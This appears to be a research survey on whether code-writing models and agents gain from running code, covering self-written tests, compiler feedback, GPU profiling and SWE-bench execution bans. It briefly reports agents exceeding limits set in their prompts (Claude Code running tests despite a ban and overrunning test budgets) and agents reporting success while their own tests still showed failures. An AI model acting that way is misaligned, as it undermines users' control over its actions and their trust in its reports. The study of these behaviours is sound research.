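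The table shows the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved after two repair rounds. For comparison, the third column uses the benchmark's own tests. In the last column, the models saw an input and the variables' values as the program ran, but not the expected answer or whether the program passed.

| Model | First program | Supplied tests, with details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, with details | Intermediate values |
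|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

All four models did better with supplied tests and worse with tests they wrote themselves. With self-written tests, scores fell more when the model received the details of a failed test than when it received only a pass or fail result, since the details may include a wrong expected answer that the model then tries to match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost ten points this way.

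The harm depends on how often the first program is already correct. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's tests rejected correct programs on 33.5% of the problems and incorrect ones on 9.8%, so about three-quarters of the failures were false alarms. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4o's programs were nearly always wrong, only about 6% of the failures were false alarms. The paper's text states the opposite about harder problems, but its chart clearly shows this pattern.

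Self-written tests should therefore help more on harder problems, and they did for GPT-4o. Two rounds of pass/fail feedback alone raised its score on medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems from 33.1% to 40.0%. The other three models gained at most 1.7 points there.

Showing the models intermediate values avoided most of the damage. In the example above, GPT-4o followed the values for the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, concluded that 4 was correct and kept its program. But the gains were small, and a difference of 0.6 points on HumanEval+ is a single problem. GPT-4o did somewhat better on MBPP+, rising from 76.5% to 79.1%. The experiment did not test whether the models improved by rereading their code without the values, so some of this gain might have come from rereading alone.

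### Deciding which tests to trust

ExeCRE, Dong and colleagues' own method, estimates whether a test's expected answer is reliable before the repair loop uses it. The model writes ten brute-force programs for the problem, which are slow but easier to get right than efficient ones. ExeCRE runs them on hundreds of small random inputs and estimates each program's reliability from how the outputs agree. If the most reliable program scores at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected answers for new tests. Otherwise the loop uses only the public tests.

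Dong and colleagues show how a majority vote, a simpler way to judge reliability, can fail. Suppose a coupon is valid for orders of at least $25 with at least three items. Three programs apply the rule correctly, two require more than $25, and two require more than three items. Five of the seven programs are right about a $25 order of five items, and five are right about a $40 order of three items. For a $25 order of three items, both bugs produce the wrong answer, so the four faulty programs outvote the three correct ones.

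ExeCRE instead uses the Dawid–Skene model, a 1979 statistical method for combining answers from people who make different kinds of mistakes. It estimates each program's error rates and which side is likely correct on each input, using each estimate to improve the other until both stabilize. In the coupon example, the three correct programs get much higher reliability estimates than the rest.

Dong and colleagues compared ExeCRE with two other repair methods over 20 rounds. ConTested revises the self-written tests as well as the code, and TextGrad relies on the model's written criticism of its own program. The table shows the percentage of the 182 LiveCodeBench problems solved.

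| Method | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 62.7 | 44.5 |
| ConTested | 55.6 | 43.6 |
| TextGrad | 69.9 | 52.6 |
| ExeCRE | 72.8 | 55.4 |

With ExeCRE, both models improved quickly from the first round and kept improving in later ones. TextGrad levelled off early, and ConTested stayed below the single-program score throughout.

ExeCRE also raised far fewer false alarms. With GPT-5.2, it criticised an already correct program on an average of 14 problems, compared with 113 for TextGrad and 105 for ConTested. GPT-5.2's first program was correct on only about 114 problems, so TextGrad apparently criticised nearly every program. It still raised accuracy by seven points, while ConTested, with slightly fewer false alarms, lowered it by seven. This may be because a model can ignore vague criticism, whereas a wrong expected answer steers it towards a specific wrong change. ConTested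 was also at a disadvantage because its original design had a stronger model or a person correct the tests.

The gain of about ten points over a single program comes partly from the public tests and up to 20 revisions. ExeCRE's lead over TextGrad, about three points for both models, is a better measure of what more reliable tests add. GPT-5.2's training data may include these problems, since they date from January to May 2025 and the data runs to August. With two older models whose training ended before the problems appeared, ExeCRE led by 1.0 and 1.6 points.

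The reliability estimates also have limits. About 12% of the brute-force programs that ExeCRE accepted were wrong for GPT-5.2, and about half were wrong for Llama 3.1 8B. With DeepSeek-V3.2, no program reached the threshold for 49% of the problems, so the loop used only the public tests. If no tests were supplied for such problems, running the code would show a user little except whether it crashed.

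## Compiler errors and facts that only running the code reveals

A strong enough model can find many bugs in a short function by rereading it, but other failures depend on facts outside the program. A library's maintainers may have renamed a function since the model finished training, or a correct program may be too slow on a particular graphics card. Compiler errors fall between these two cases. The rules of a programming language are public, but models learn some languages poorly, and a compiler also reads library code that may not be in the model's training data or prompt.

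### Compiler feedback in Rust

A compiler translates source code into a form that the machine can run and rejects programs that break the language's rules. It does not need to run the program. Some build tools do run scripts that come with a project, however, so compiling unfamiliar code still calls for a sandbox. Rust's compiler is unusually strict and rejects, for example, a program that changes data while another part of the program still holds a reference to it. Python has no comparable step, so a call to a missing function fails only when that line runs.

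In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models two Rust tasks: translating C libraries, and writing small command-line tools using library functions that had recently changed. Each model either made a single attempt or received the compiler's errors and tried again, for up to 20 rounds on translation and 15 on the changed libraries. No program ran until the final unit tests. The table shows the results for three of the models, as percentages of all outputs.

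| Task and model | Compiles, one attempt | Correct, one attempt | Compiles, with feedback | Correct, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.2 | 32.0 | 92.5 | 61.0 |
| Translation, GPT-5.3 Codex | 53.9 | 35.5 | 96.1 | 61.0 |
| Translation, Qwen3.5 9B | 14.5 | 8.3 | 64.0 | 30.3 |
| Changed libraries, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 93.3 | 85.0 |
| Changed libraries, GPT-5.3 Codex | 35.0 | 35.0 | 86.7 | 75.0 |
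| Changed libraries, Qwen3.5 9B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 56.7 | 48.3 |

Across all seven models, average correctness rose from 25% to 50% on translation and from 28% to 69% on the changed libraries. An assistant allowed to compile its programs but not run them could have made the same gains.

On translation, compiler feedback improved accuracy by getting more programs to compile. Of Opus 4.8's translations that compiled, 66% passed the unit tests, whether the model had a single attempt or received feedback. With feedback, this share fell by ten points for Qwen3.5 9B and slightly for the other models. The feedback therefore did not reduce errors of logic, which left about a third of Opus 4.8's compiling translations wrong.

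Part of the gain probably came from the extra attempts alone. The paper's proposed method, generative compilation, gives a better idea of how much the messages help. It checks a program while the model is still writing it, by filling the unfinished parts with placeholders and passing the result to the ordinary compiler. The overall limit on rounds stayed the same.

With these earlier messages, the average compiler error rate fell from 20.7% to 13.1%. GLM 5.2's correctness on the changed libraries rose from 53.3% to 71.7%, though for most models correctness changed by only a few points. Reports on finished files averaged 13.8 errors, compared with 5.5 for unfinished files, because one early mistake can cause many others further down. Shorter, earlier reports seem to be easier for a model to act on.

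### Languages that models barely know

Compiler feedback should matter most in languages with little training data. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) reports that models writing Gleam or MoonBit, two new languages, solve fewer than 20% of problems in most cases. The main cause is invalid syntax, which makes them fail even trivial tasks.

In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a rare language with a very strict type system. They also tried several kinds of help on the exercises it failed at first.

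| Help given to GPT-5 | Exercises solved, of 56 |
|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 22 |
| Failed tests from the exercise website, up to five rounds | 27 |
| A guide to common Idris errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 |
| The official Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

GPT-5 solved only 12 more exercises when given the reference manual, which describes the rules it was breaking, compared with 32 more in the compiler loop. The loop allowed far more attempts, but repetition is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because GPT-5 solved no more exercises with five rounds of feedback from the website than with one. Compiler errors also identify the line that breaks a rule, which a general manual can't do.

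Most of the loop's rounds dealt with compiler errors, and few failed tests remained once a program compiled, so GPT-5 could probably have made much of this gain without running its programs. The exercises are easy for GPT-5 when the language isn't an obstacle, since it solved 45 of the 50 that also exist in Python. The Rust translations had harder logic, which is probably why so many compiled but still failed.

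### Programs that compile and are still wrong

The gap between code that compiles and code that works is also wide in hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips. According to *CPPL* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex wrote syntactically valid code in 95.7% of attempts on one benchmark, but the best score for working designs was 72.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier repair system, RTLFixer, resolved 98.5% of the compilation errors in its test set. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) reports that extending it to logic errors brought little improvement.

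In *Inference-Time Scaling in Agentic Hardware Verification Workflows* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a testbench, which is a program that exercises a chip design. With raw feedback from the tools, the model got the testbench to compile without errors, but the testbench still mishandled the communication protocol. Structured feedback that identified this fault then raised the quality score by 0.61, compared with 0.23 for the raw feedback, and added less to the cost. These figures come from five runs on one design.

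Giving a model the results of running its code does not always lead it to a correct program. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, had GPT-4o mini translate 50 C files into Rust. Their feedback loop first returned compiler errors to the model. Once a translation compiled, the loop ran it and the original on automatically generated inputs and returned any input on which the two behaved differently.

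With five independent runs per file, the share of files with at least one compiling translation rose from 88% to 100% over four rounds of feedback. The share with a translation that behaved like the original rose only from 69% to 79%, and nearly all of that gain came in the first round. Repair loops for Python were similarly better at fixing name errors than wrong answers.

A compile rate on its own is weak evidence that a program works. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, gave 16 models a C compiler and up to five rounds on 699 tasks. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. But they measured only the programs' similarity to reference solutions and did not test their output, so the results don't show how many of the additional programs that compiled did what the task asked.

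### Libraries that change between versions

In Python, a mismatch between code and a library usually appears when the program runs. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) presents 328 problems that each specify a library version and depend on something that changed between versions. For example, version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn replaced the parameter `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, but GPT-4o mini still used `bw`. All the versions date from 2023 or earlier, so the models had probably seen them in training, and the difficulty is not mixing them up.

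The table compares a single attempt with two kinds of help. In one, a search system added up to three pages of library documentation to the prompt. In the other, the model received the error from a visible test and revised its code. Scores are percentages on the hidden tests.

| Model | One attempt | With documentation | After an error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
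| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 61.3 |

Error messages helped all five models more than documentation did, but the comparison favours error messages. The models got another attempt along with the error messages, and the search system found only about half of the relevant documentation pages. Some messages may also contain the answer. In the seaborn example, the message from the failed check includes an instruction to use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead. That hint was written for the benchmark, and an ordinary program might fail with a much less helpful message.

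The repairs also fitted the visible tests better than the hidden ones. GPT-4.1 scored 0.6 points higher on the visible tests than on the hidden tests at the first attempt, and 13.4 points higher after the repair.

A test of agents gives better evidence that running code helps beyond reading about it. Misra and colleagues let three models search the web, with and without a sandbox that had the right library versions installed. The sandbox raised the score in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained between 7 and 14 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained at most about five points and lost two with one search tool.

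Documentation in the prompt can supply some of the facts that a model would otherwise learn by running the code. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, asked 11 older or small models to use 270 Python functions that had changed after the models' training. Among programs that used the updated function, 42.55% ran without error when the prompt only described the change, and 66.36% did when it included the full documentation. Prompts that asked the models to reason first or to check their own code raised the rate by about 11 points. Programs that ran without error may still have given wrong results.

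Documentation can also be missing or out of date, whereas the installed library's source code always matches the installed version. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai et al., 2026) describes a system that finds the relevant parts of that source code and adds them to the prompt. On 316 tasks, each tested with older and newer library versions, the system did better than retrieving documentation. An assistant that is allowed to read files but not run commands could use the same approach.

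### Type checkers and other static tools

Static analysis examines code without running it. A type checker, for example, reports calls that don't match the functions and data types a library declares. The Rust compiler does this for every program, but type checking is optional in Python, and many Python libraries declare few types.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors static analysis tools catch in Python code written by six models, most of them now old. The tools detected between 16% and 70% of all errors, and between 14% and 85% of the errors where the model had invented a library feature. The team then checked by hand which errors a static method could plausibly catch, and put the upper limit at between 48.5% and 77%.

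Type checkers can also raise false alarms. On tasks that draw on 139 libraries, the type checker Pyright detected 20% of GPT-4's faulty programs, and only about a third of the programs it flagged were faulty. A repair loop that relied on Pyright for these tasks would send many working programs back for correction. A failed run is much less likely to be a false alarm, provided the test is correct.

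Stiévenart, Klein and Avellaneda (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, passed security warnings to models while they were writing code. This used 0.9 to 1.9 times the output tokens of a single attempt, compared with up to 24.1 times for iterative methods. But when a warning contradicted the task, the models tended to follow the warning and break the program. The team recommends filtering out such warnings first.

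### Changes that raise no error

Some library changes cause no warning or crash. After one upgrade, a program may print "3" where it used to print "Priority.HIGH". In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite, many of them silent like this one. For each task, they built every possible repair from a set of code fragments, ran them all, and counted how many wrong repairs would pass a pre-release check.

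A check that used only typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input suggested by the release note for the change cut this to 6.5%. Both checks required running the code, but running it exposed the fault only when the input triggered the behaviour that had changed.

The extra input was less effective at catching a stronger model's mistakes. When GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote whole programs, few of them were wrong. Of the wrong ones that ran cleanly on the typical input, 71% passed the original check and 48% still passed with the extra input.

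If a test fails after a library upgrade, running the code can also help find the cause. BBCFixer, the system in *Who Broke Me?* (2026), runs the failing test under the old and new library versions and looks for the behaviour that changed. Comparing the two versions' source code could in principle reveal the same change, but most of the differences may be unrelated to the failure.

### Speed on real hardware

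Speed is harder to judge by reading the code, because it depends on the machine. *KernelBench* (2025) tests whether models can write fast GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. A kernel has to give the right answer and run faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

The benchmark allows up to ten turns, and after each one the model can receive its previous kernel, any compiler or execution errors, and a profile, which records how the program spent its time. Across models and difficulty levels, this process produced better results than a single attempt, and models were best at fixing kernels that failed to run. So part of the improvement came from fixing errors, which doesn't require measuring speed.

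*KernelBenchX* (2026) separates getting a kernel to work from making it fast. The systems it tested received compilation errors and wrong results but no performance profiles. Further rounds of feedback produced more correct kernels, but the average speedup fell. The kernels fixed in later rounds were consistently slower than those that had worked from the start, which can lower the average even if no kernel gets slower. For example, if five kernels work at first with an average speedup of 1.5, and later rounds fix five more that average 0.9, the overall average drops to 1.2. The error messages contained no information about how to speed up the kernels. Programs that exceeded the time limit in Zhang and Kothari's LeetCode experiment were hard to repair for much the same reason.

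A profile supplies some of the missing information. *KernelFoundry* (2026) gives the model the kernel's running time, how heavily it uses the processor's arithmetic units, how close it comes to the maximum rate of memory access, and whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck. A model could sometimes work out the bottleneck by reading the code. For example, adding two long lists of four-byte numbers moves 12 bytes for every addition, so memory will limit the speed on any modern graphics processor. But only a measurement can show that a kernel reaches only 45% of the maximum memory access rate.

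*Less is more* (2026) compared five conditions on 48 kernels: no profile, a randomly chosen one, the best fixed set of measurements, a set chosen for each kernel by a trained system, and the best possible set for each kernel. Profiles consistently helped, and they helped more when the measurements were chosen for each kernel. But in Verma's experiments, small models gained almost nothing from test output on short Python functions. Profiles may help more because a model can't work out memory measurements from the code, as it often can with a failed test.

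A specification sheet for the graphics processor could give a model some of the information in a profile, but it is unclear how much of the gain from profiling the sheet alone would provide. None of the methods in *KernelBenchX* took hardware details as an explicit input.

### Information that repair rounds do not provide

Even repeated error messages may leave out facts that the project already contains. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 304 Java methods and removed the code that raises exceptions, which report that something has gone wrong. Models had to restore this code so that the developers' tests passed. A plain prompt contained only the method and the tests for the missing exceptions.

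The other prompts added information from the project, some of which required running the tests beforehand. The table shows the percentage of methods for which at least one of five samples from Qwen2.5-Coder 32B passed.

| Information added to the plain prompt | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4 |
| Which lines the tests reach | 73.0 |
| Exceptions already thrown during the tests | 73.5 |
| Tests of the method's normal behaviour | 74.0 |
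| How to construct the required exceptions | 78.5 |
| Methods and variables available to the code | 82.1 |
| All of the above | 86.2 |
| None, with up to four repair rounds | 84.5 |
| All of the above, with up to four repair rounds | 96.2 |

After four repair rounds, the plain prompt still trailed the full one by 11.75 points. Most successful repairs happened in the first round. A compiler error can show that a method doesn't exist, but it generally doesn't list the methods that do, so the model may keep guessing.

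The list of available methods and variables, which came from static analysis without running any code, raised the score by 8.7 points, compared with 11.1 for the four repair rounds. The records of what happened during the tests added almost nothing by themselves, perhaps because the model had to work out what they implied for the code, whereas it could use a method name directly.

The full prompt's lead after repair shrank to 7.4 points when Zhong and colleagues added automatically generated tests. They tried repair with only one model. GPT-5 Mini also did better with the full prompt before any repair, at 97.9% compared with 89.7%. For Qwen2.5-Coder, four repair rounds added ten points to the full prompt's score, almost as much as they added to the plain prompt's, so running the code still helped when the prompt supplied the missing information.

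## Agents on real repositories, with and without execution

Zhong and colleagues had to put the names of a project's methods into the prompt because their models could not look them up. A coding agent can search the project, open every file that calls a function, and read the existing tests without running the project's code. A ban on execution might therefore reduce accuracy less for an agent than for a model that writes one function from a short description.

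Agentless, an early system for fixing issues in real projects, achieved competitive scores on SWE-bench even though its model never revises a patch after reading test results. The system follows a fixed sequence in which the model finds the code to change and writes patches, and a final step validates them. But as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Run or Not to Run*, Agentless removed the agent's free choice of actions as well as its access to execution, so its scores can't show how much execution alone contributes.

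### How often agents run tests

Lin and colleagues first examined 7,745 records of agents working on SWE-bench issues, taken from submissions to the benchmark's public leaderboard. The records covered four agents and 12 models. Agents ran tests 8.8 times per issue on average, but OpenHands, an open-source agent, averaged 18.7 runs with Claude Sonnet 4, while mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple agent, averaged only 2.0 with GPT-5.2.

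About 58% of the test runs passed, and runs late in a session passed more often than early ones. With OpenHands and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72%. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents come to understand the issue better and choose better tests. Another, simpler explanation is that early in a session, an agent often runs a test to reproduce the bug, and that test is supposed to fail.

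### Five levels of access

These records can't show whether the tests helped, because each agent decided when to run them. For a controlled comparison, Lin and colleagues gave the first 100 issues in SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 in SWE-bench Verified to three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Each agent attempted every issue once at each of five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

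At the lowest level, the prompt told the agent not to run test tools or the project's test scripts, and said that the project's dependencies were missing. The agent could still read and edit files and use a plain Python interpreter for simple commands. Of the three middle levels, one allowed a single test run, one allowed three, and one only reminded the agent that each run had a cost. The highest level had no restrictions. The table compares the lowest and highest levels, with 100 issues in each row.

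| Agent and benchmark | Solved, no execution | Solved, unrestricted | Solved only with execution | Solved only without | Tokens saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 64 | 6 | 5 | 56% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 67 | 9 | 6 | 62% |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 73 | 3 | 4 | 14% |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 75 | 3 | 1 | 1% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 26% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 68% |

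For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, unrestricted execution raised the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 points, but none of the six differences was statistically significant. Execution apparently helped in 29 cases and hurt in 24, which Lin and colleagues interpret as roughly equal proportions. Some of these 53 changes probably had nothing to do with execution, because an agent can solve an issue on one try and fail it on the next under the same conditions.

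On Verified, banning execution cut Claude Code's average use from 167,000 tokens per issue to 63,000, and its time from about 21 minutes to under 10. Codex used about 540,000 tokens per issue on Verified with or without execution.

The middle levels are harder to interpret because the agents often ignored their budgets. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code started more than six per issue. OpenCode did best at this level, solving 14 issues on Lite and 17 on Verified. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the limit on execution, since test output can fill the small context window of OpenCode's model. OpenCode did submit an empty patch less often than when it had no restrictions. But it still started 11 to 13 test runs per issue, about as many as with no limit, so something else about the prompt may have made the difference.

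### Why so few results changed

Agents can find faulty code by reproducing the bug and reading the error message, but the commercial agents seldom needed to run code for this. On issues that an agent failed both with and without execution, it edited at least one of the right files in about 85% to 91% of cases, and the rates with and without execution differed by less than two percentage points. On issues that an agent solved both times, the rate was more than 95% with or without execution, but this is weaker evidence because a patch is unlikely to pass the official tests without changing the right file.

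Claude Code ran tests or scripts before its first edit on 55% of the issues it solved at both levels. Only about half of those runs returned a useful clue, such as a file path or a line number. The others returned setup errors or messages that didn't show where the bug was.

The commercial agents made only one edit in 54% to 66% of cases, whether or not they could run code, so they usually did not revise their first patch. When an agent tests a patch and then leaves it unchanged, the test has not affected the answer, though it may have given the agent more reason to trust the patch.

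The tests also failed to expose many wrong patches. When the commercial agents tested a patch but still failed the task, at least one test run had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. The paper's tables give different counts of failed cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A single passing run also shows little, because it may have covered only part of the change. OpenCode usually failed earlier. It tested its patch in about half of its failed cases, and only 11% of those included a passing run.

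Execution might still matter more for complicated bugs. Lin and colleagues grouped the Verified issues by the number of separate blocks of code that the official fix changed. On the 13 issues with four or more blocks, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it, while Codex solved eight either way. They conclude that the results refute the idea that harder bugs benefit more from execution, but 13 issues are too few to support that conclusion.

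### How firm the result is

The ban was mostly an instruction in the prompt, and Claude Code did not always follow it. It tried to run tests on 18 of the Lite issues and 16 of the Verified issues, and about half of those runs returned a usable pass or fail. When Lin and colleagues excluded these issues, the gap in favour of execution was 1.2 points on Lite and 4.8 on Verified. They also repeated the Verified experiment using Claude Code's permission settings to block the test commands. Claude Code solved 63 issues under this ban, compared with 67 when it could run the tests.

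Codex tried to run a test only once under the ban, so its results are the cleanest in the experiment. It solved 147 of the 200 issues without execution and 148 with it.

A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, so Lin and colleagues used an equivalence test to find out whether the two levels were practically equal. The test checks whether the data rule out a difference of five points or more in either direction. Only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, passed. The others were inconclusive because 100 issues are too few for this test.

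Pooling the commercial agents gives a more precise estimate. In 400 pairs of attempts, they solved 21 issues only with execution and 16 only without it. The 95% interval for the effect of execution runs from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about four. So banning execution might well have lowered these agents' solve rate by three or four points, but a drop of ten points is very unlikely on these issues.

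The models may also have memorized some of the fixes, because the issues are public Python bugs. In its audit, OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some SWE-bench fixes from memory. A model that has memorized a fix has less need to test it, so the experiment could understate the value of execution on new bugs.

To check for memorized fixes, Lin and colleagues compared each agent's patches with and without execution. The two patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex, so word-for-word recall can't explain most of the results. But a model might have memorized what was wrong with the code and still write the fix differently each time. Lin and colleagues also argue that OpenCode's model finished training before OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI selected those issues from a set that was already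 public in 2023. OpenCode also solved so few issues that it had little accuracy to lose without execution.

Even under a perfectly enforced ban on running code, Claude Code and Codex would have far more to work with than a suggestion-only assistant, because they could search the whole project and revise their patches over many turns. The small loss therefore applies to agents that can read code but not run it. An assistant that sees only the text a user pastes into a chat could lose much more.

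### Other models and harder issues

Experiments with other models found larger losses. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenHands with GPT-5.4 and three open models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5). They used SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro (which has harder issues) and SWE-bench Multilingual (which covers several programming languages). They ran the agent both in the usual environment, with the project's dependencies and test tools installed, and in a bare Linux system containing only the project's files.

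Without the prepared environment, the resolve rate fell by an average of 7.1 points, and by 13.9 in the worst case. GPT-5.4 lost only 3.0 to 4.0 points on each benchmark, so the three open models lost about 8 on average. The agents could still run any command in the bare system and may have tested small pieces of code there. A strict ban on running code could lower the resolve rate further.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. Its solve rate fell from 59.6% to 50.2% on Verified, from 41.3% to 38.3% on Multilingual and from 32.3% to 26.0% on Pro. The drop on Pro was smaller than on Verified in percentage points but larger relative to the starting rate, about a fifth compared with a sixth.

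Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar working conditions. When Zeng and colleagues trained this small model on attempts recorded in full environments, it lost an average of 9.4 points in the bare system, compared with 7.1 when they trained it on attempts from the bare system. An agent that has learned to test everything may waste effort when it can't run tests, and some of that waste is avoidable.

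*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that three open models lost 10 to 17 points when the prompt forbade running Python for any purpose. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, fell from 80.2% to 69.5% on Verified. The agents in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) could run code in every condition, so that paper does not measure the effect of a ban.

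Losses of 10 points or more on hundreds of issues are too large to be chance, and they are evidence against the view that execution makes little difference to agents in general. Across these experiments, the commercial models lost between zero and about five points without execution, while the larger open models usually lost more. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B lost nothing, but it seldom reached a passing test. Execution may matter most to models that are good enough to use a test result but not to predict it.

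Another possibility is that OpenAI's models depend less on testing. GPT-5.2 ran few tests in the leaderboard records, though it could have run more. The experiments also used different prompts, tools and restrictions, so they can't show which explanation is right. Someone considering a ban on execution should measure the loss with the model they plan to use, because a figure from Codex could greatly understate the loss for an open model.

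### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent can run the project's existing tests or write new ones. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write new tests in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using mini-SWE-agent on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the issues and wrote a test file on 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved almost as many, 71.8%, but wrote a test file on only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote one on 97.6%.

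These models differ in much more than how they test, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt. They asked two models that had written fewer tests to write at least one new test file, and told two that had written many not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after | Change | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | 0 | +9% |
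| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −5 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −13 | −49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −9 | −33% |

None of the changes in the number of solved issues was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues avoid calling the prompts equally effective, because the 95% interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Together, the two models told to avoid test files solved 22 fewer issues in 1,000 attempts, which could be chance or a small real loss. The models followed the instruction only partly: Kimi gave up test files on 68% of the issues and DeepSeek on 75%.

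The instruction also left the agents free to run the project's own tests or type a short check into the command line. The experiment therefore measures the value of writing test files when other ways of testing remain, which is probably much less than the value of being able to run code at all.

When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for an issue, they contained about 20 statements that printed a value and only five that checked one automatically. The other models also printed more values than they checked. So the agents used many of these files to see what the program returned and judge for themselves whether it was right, whereas the tests in a benchmark check this automatically.

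Results also differed between the two prompts on issues where testing behavior stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro wrote test files under both prompts on 305 issues. It solved nine of them only with the new prompt and ten only with the old one. This is another reason to interpret the 29 and 24 cases in Lin and colleagues' experiment cautiously.

### When the agent's tests pass and the official tests fail

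Since SWE-bench withholds the official tests, an agent has to choose its own. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, give an example from SWE-bench Pro in which an agent chose badly. A book catalogue needed a function to recognise items that are not books, such as DVDs, from a description of their format. Using mini-SWE-agent, the model MiniMax-M3 wrote, in essence:

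```python
def is_nonbook(binding, nonbooks):
    return any(word in binding for word in nonbooks)
```

The list `nonbooks` contains entries such as "DVD" and "Audio Cassette". The function gave the right answers when the agent tested it on "DVD", "Audiobook", "paperback" and "Hardcover", but the agent never tried a list entry with different capitalization. The official tests also included "dvd" and "audio cassette", and the function failed on both because Python's string comparison is case-sensitive.

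*Done, But Still Working* (2026) measures how often a patch that passes a test chosen by the agent also passes the hidden tests. It examines 893 runs with Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, at the point where the agent first passed such a test. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the test file or module that held the hidden tests, but without the hidden tests included. In those runs, the patch passed the hidden tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% when the agent had run other tests from the project or only its own script.

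Choosing the right part of the test suite therefore helped, but 28% of those patches were still wrong. Among mini-SWE-agent runs that passed a self-chosen test, 25% to 34% did so with a patch that failed the hidden tests, and only 2% to 6% went on to produce a correct one.

Running the project's whole test suite does not solve the problem either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) analyses 300 requests that coding agents failed. In 184 of them, the agent's last test run passed and the agent reported success. In half of those cases, that run was the project's own suite. Existing tests can show that a change hasn't broken old behaviour, but they often don't cover the new behaviour the user asked for.

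In at least 43 of the 300 failures, the agent's own output named a test that later failed in the official grading, and its last mention of that test still reported a failure. The agent had a test that showed the fault but submitted the patch without fixing it.

The official tests are sometimes at fault instead. Liu and colleagues had three people examine 234 SWE-bench Pro issues that MiniMax-M3 had failed with two agents. They judged 94 patches from one agent and 96 from the other to be correct. In one example, the issue named a single new function, but the official tests also called five helper functions by the names used in the original fix. The agent could not have known those names. Its patch had the same design but different names, so the tests did not compile.

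If those judgements are right, the official scores on the 731 issues in SWE-bench Pro were about 13 points too low for both agents. The same cause may explain some of the cases in which Lin and colleagues' agents passed their own tests but failed the official ones. Those agents worked on issues from different benchmarks, however, so the rate on SWE-bench Pro can't be applied directly.

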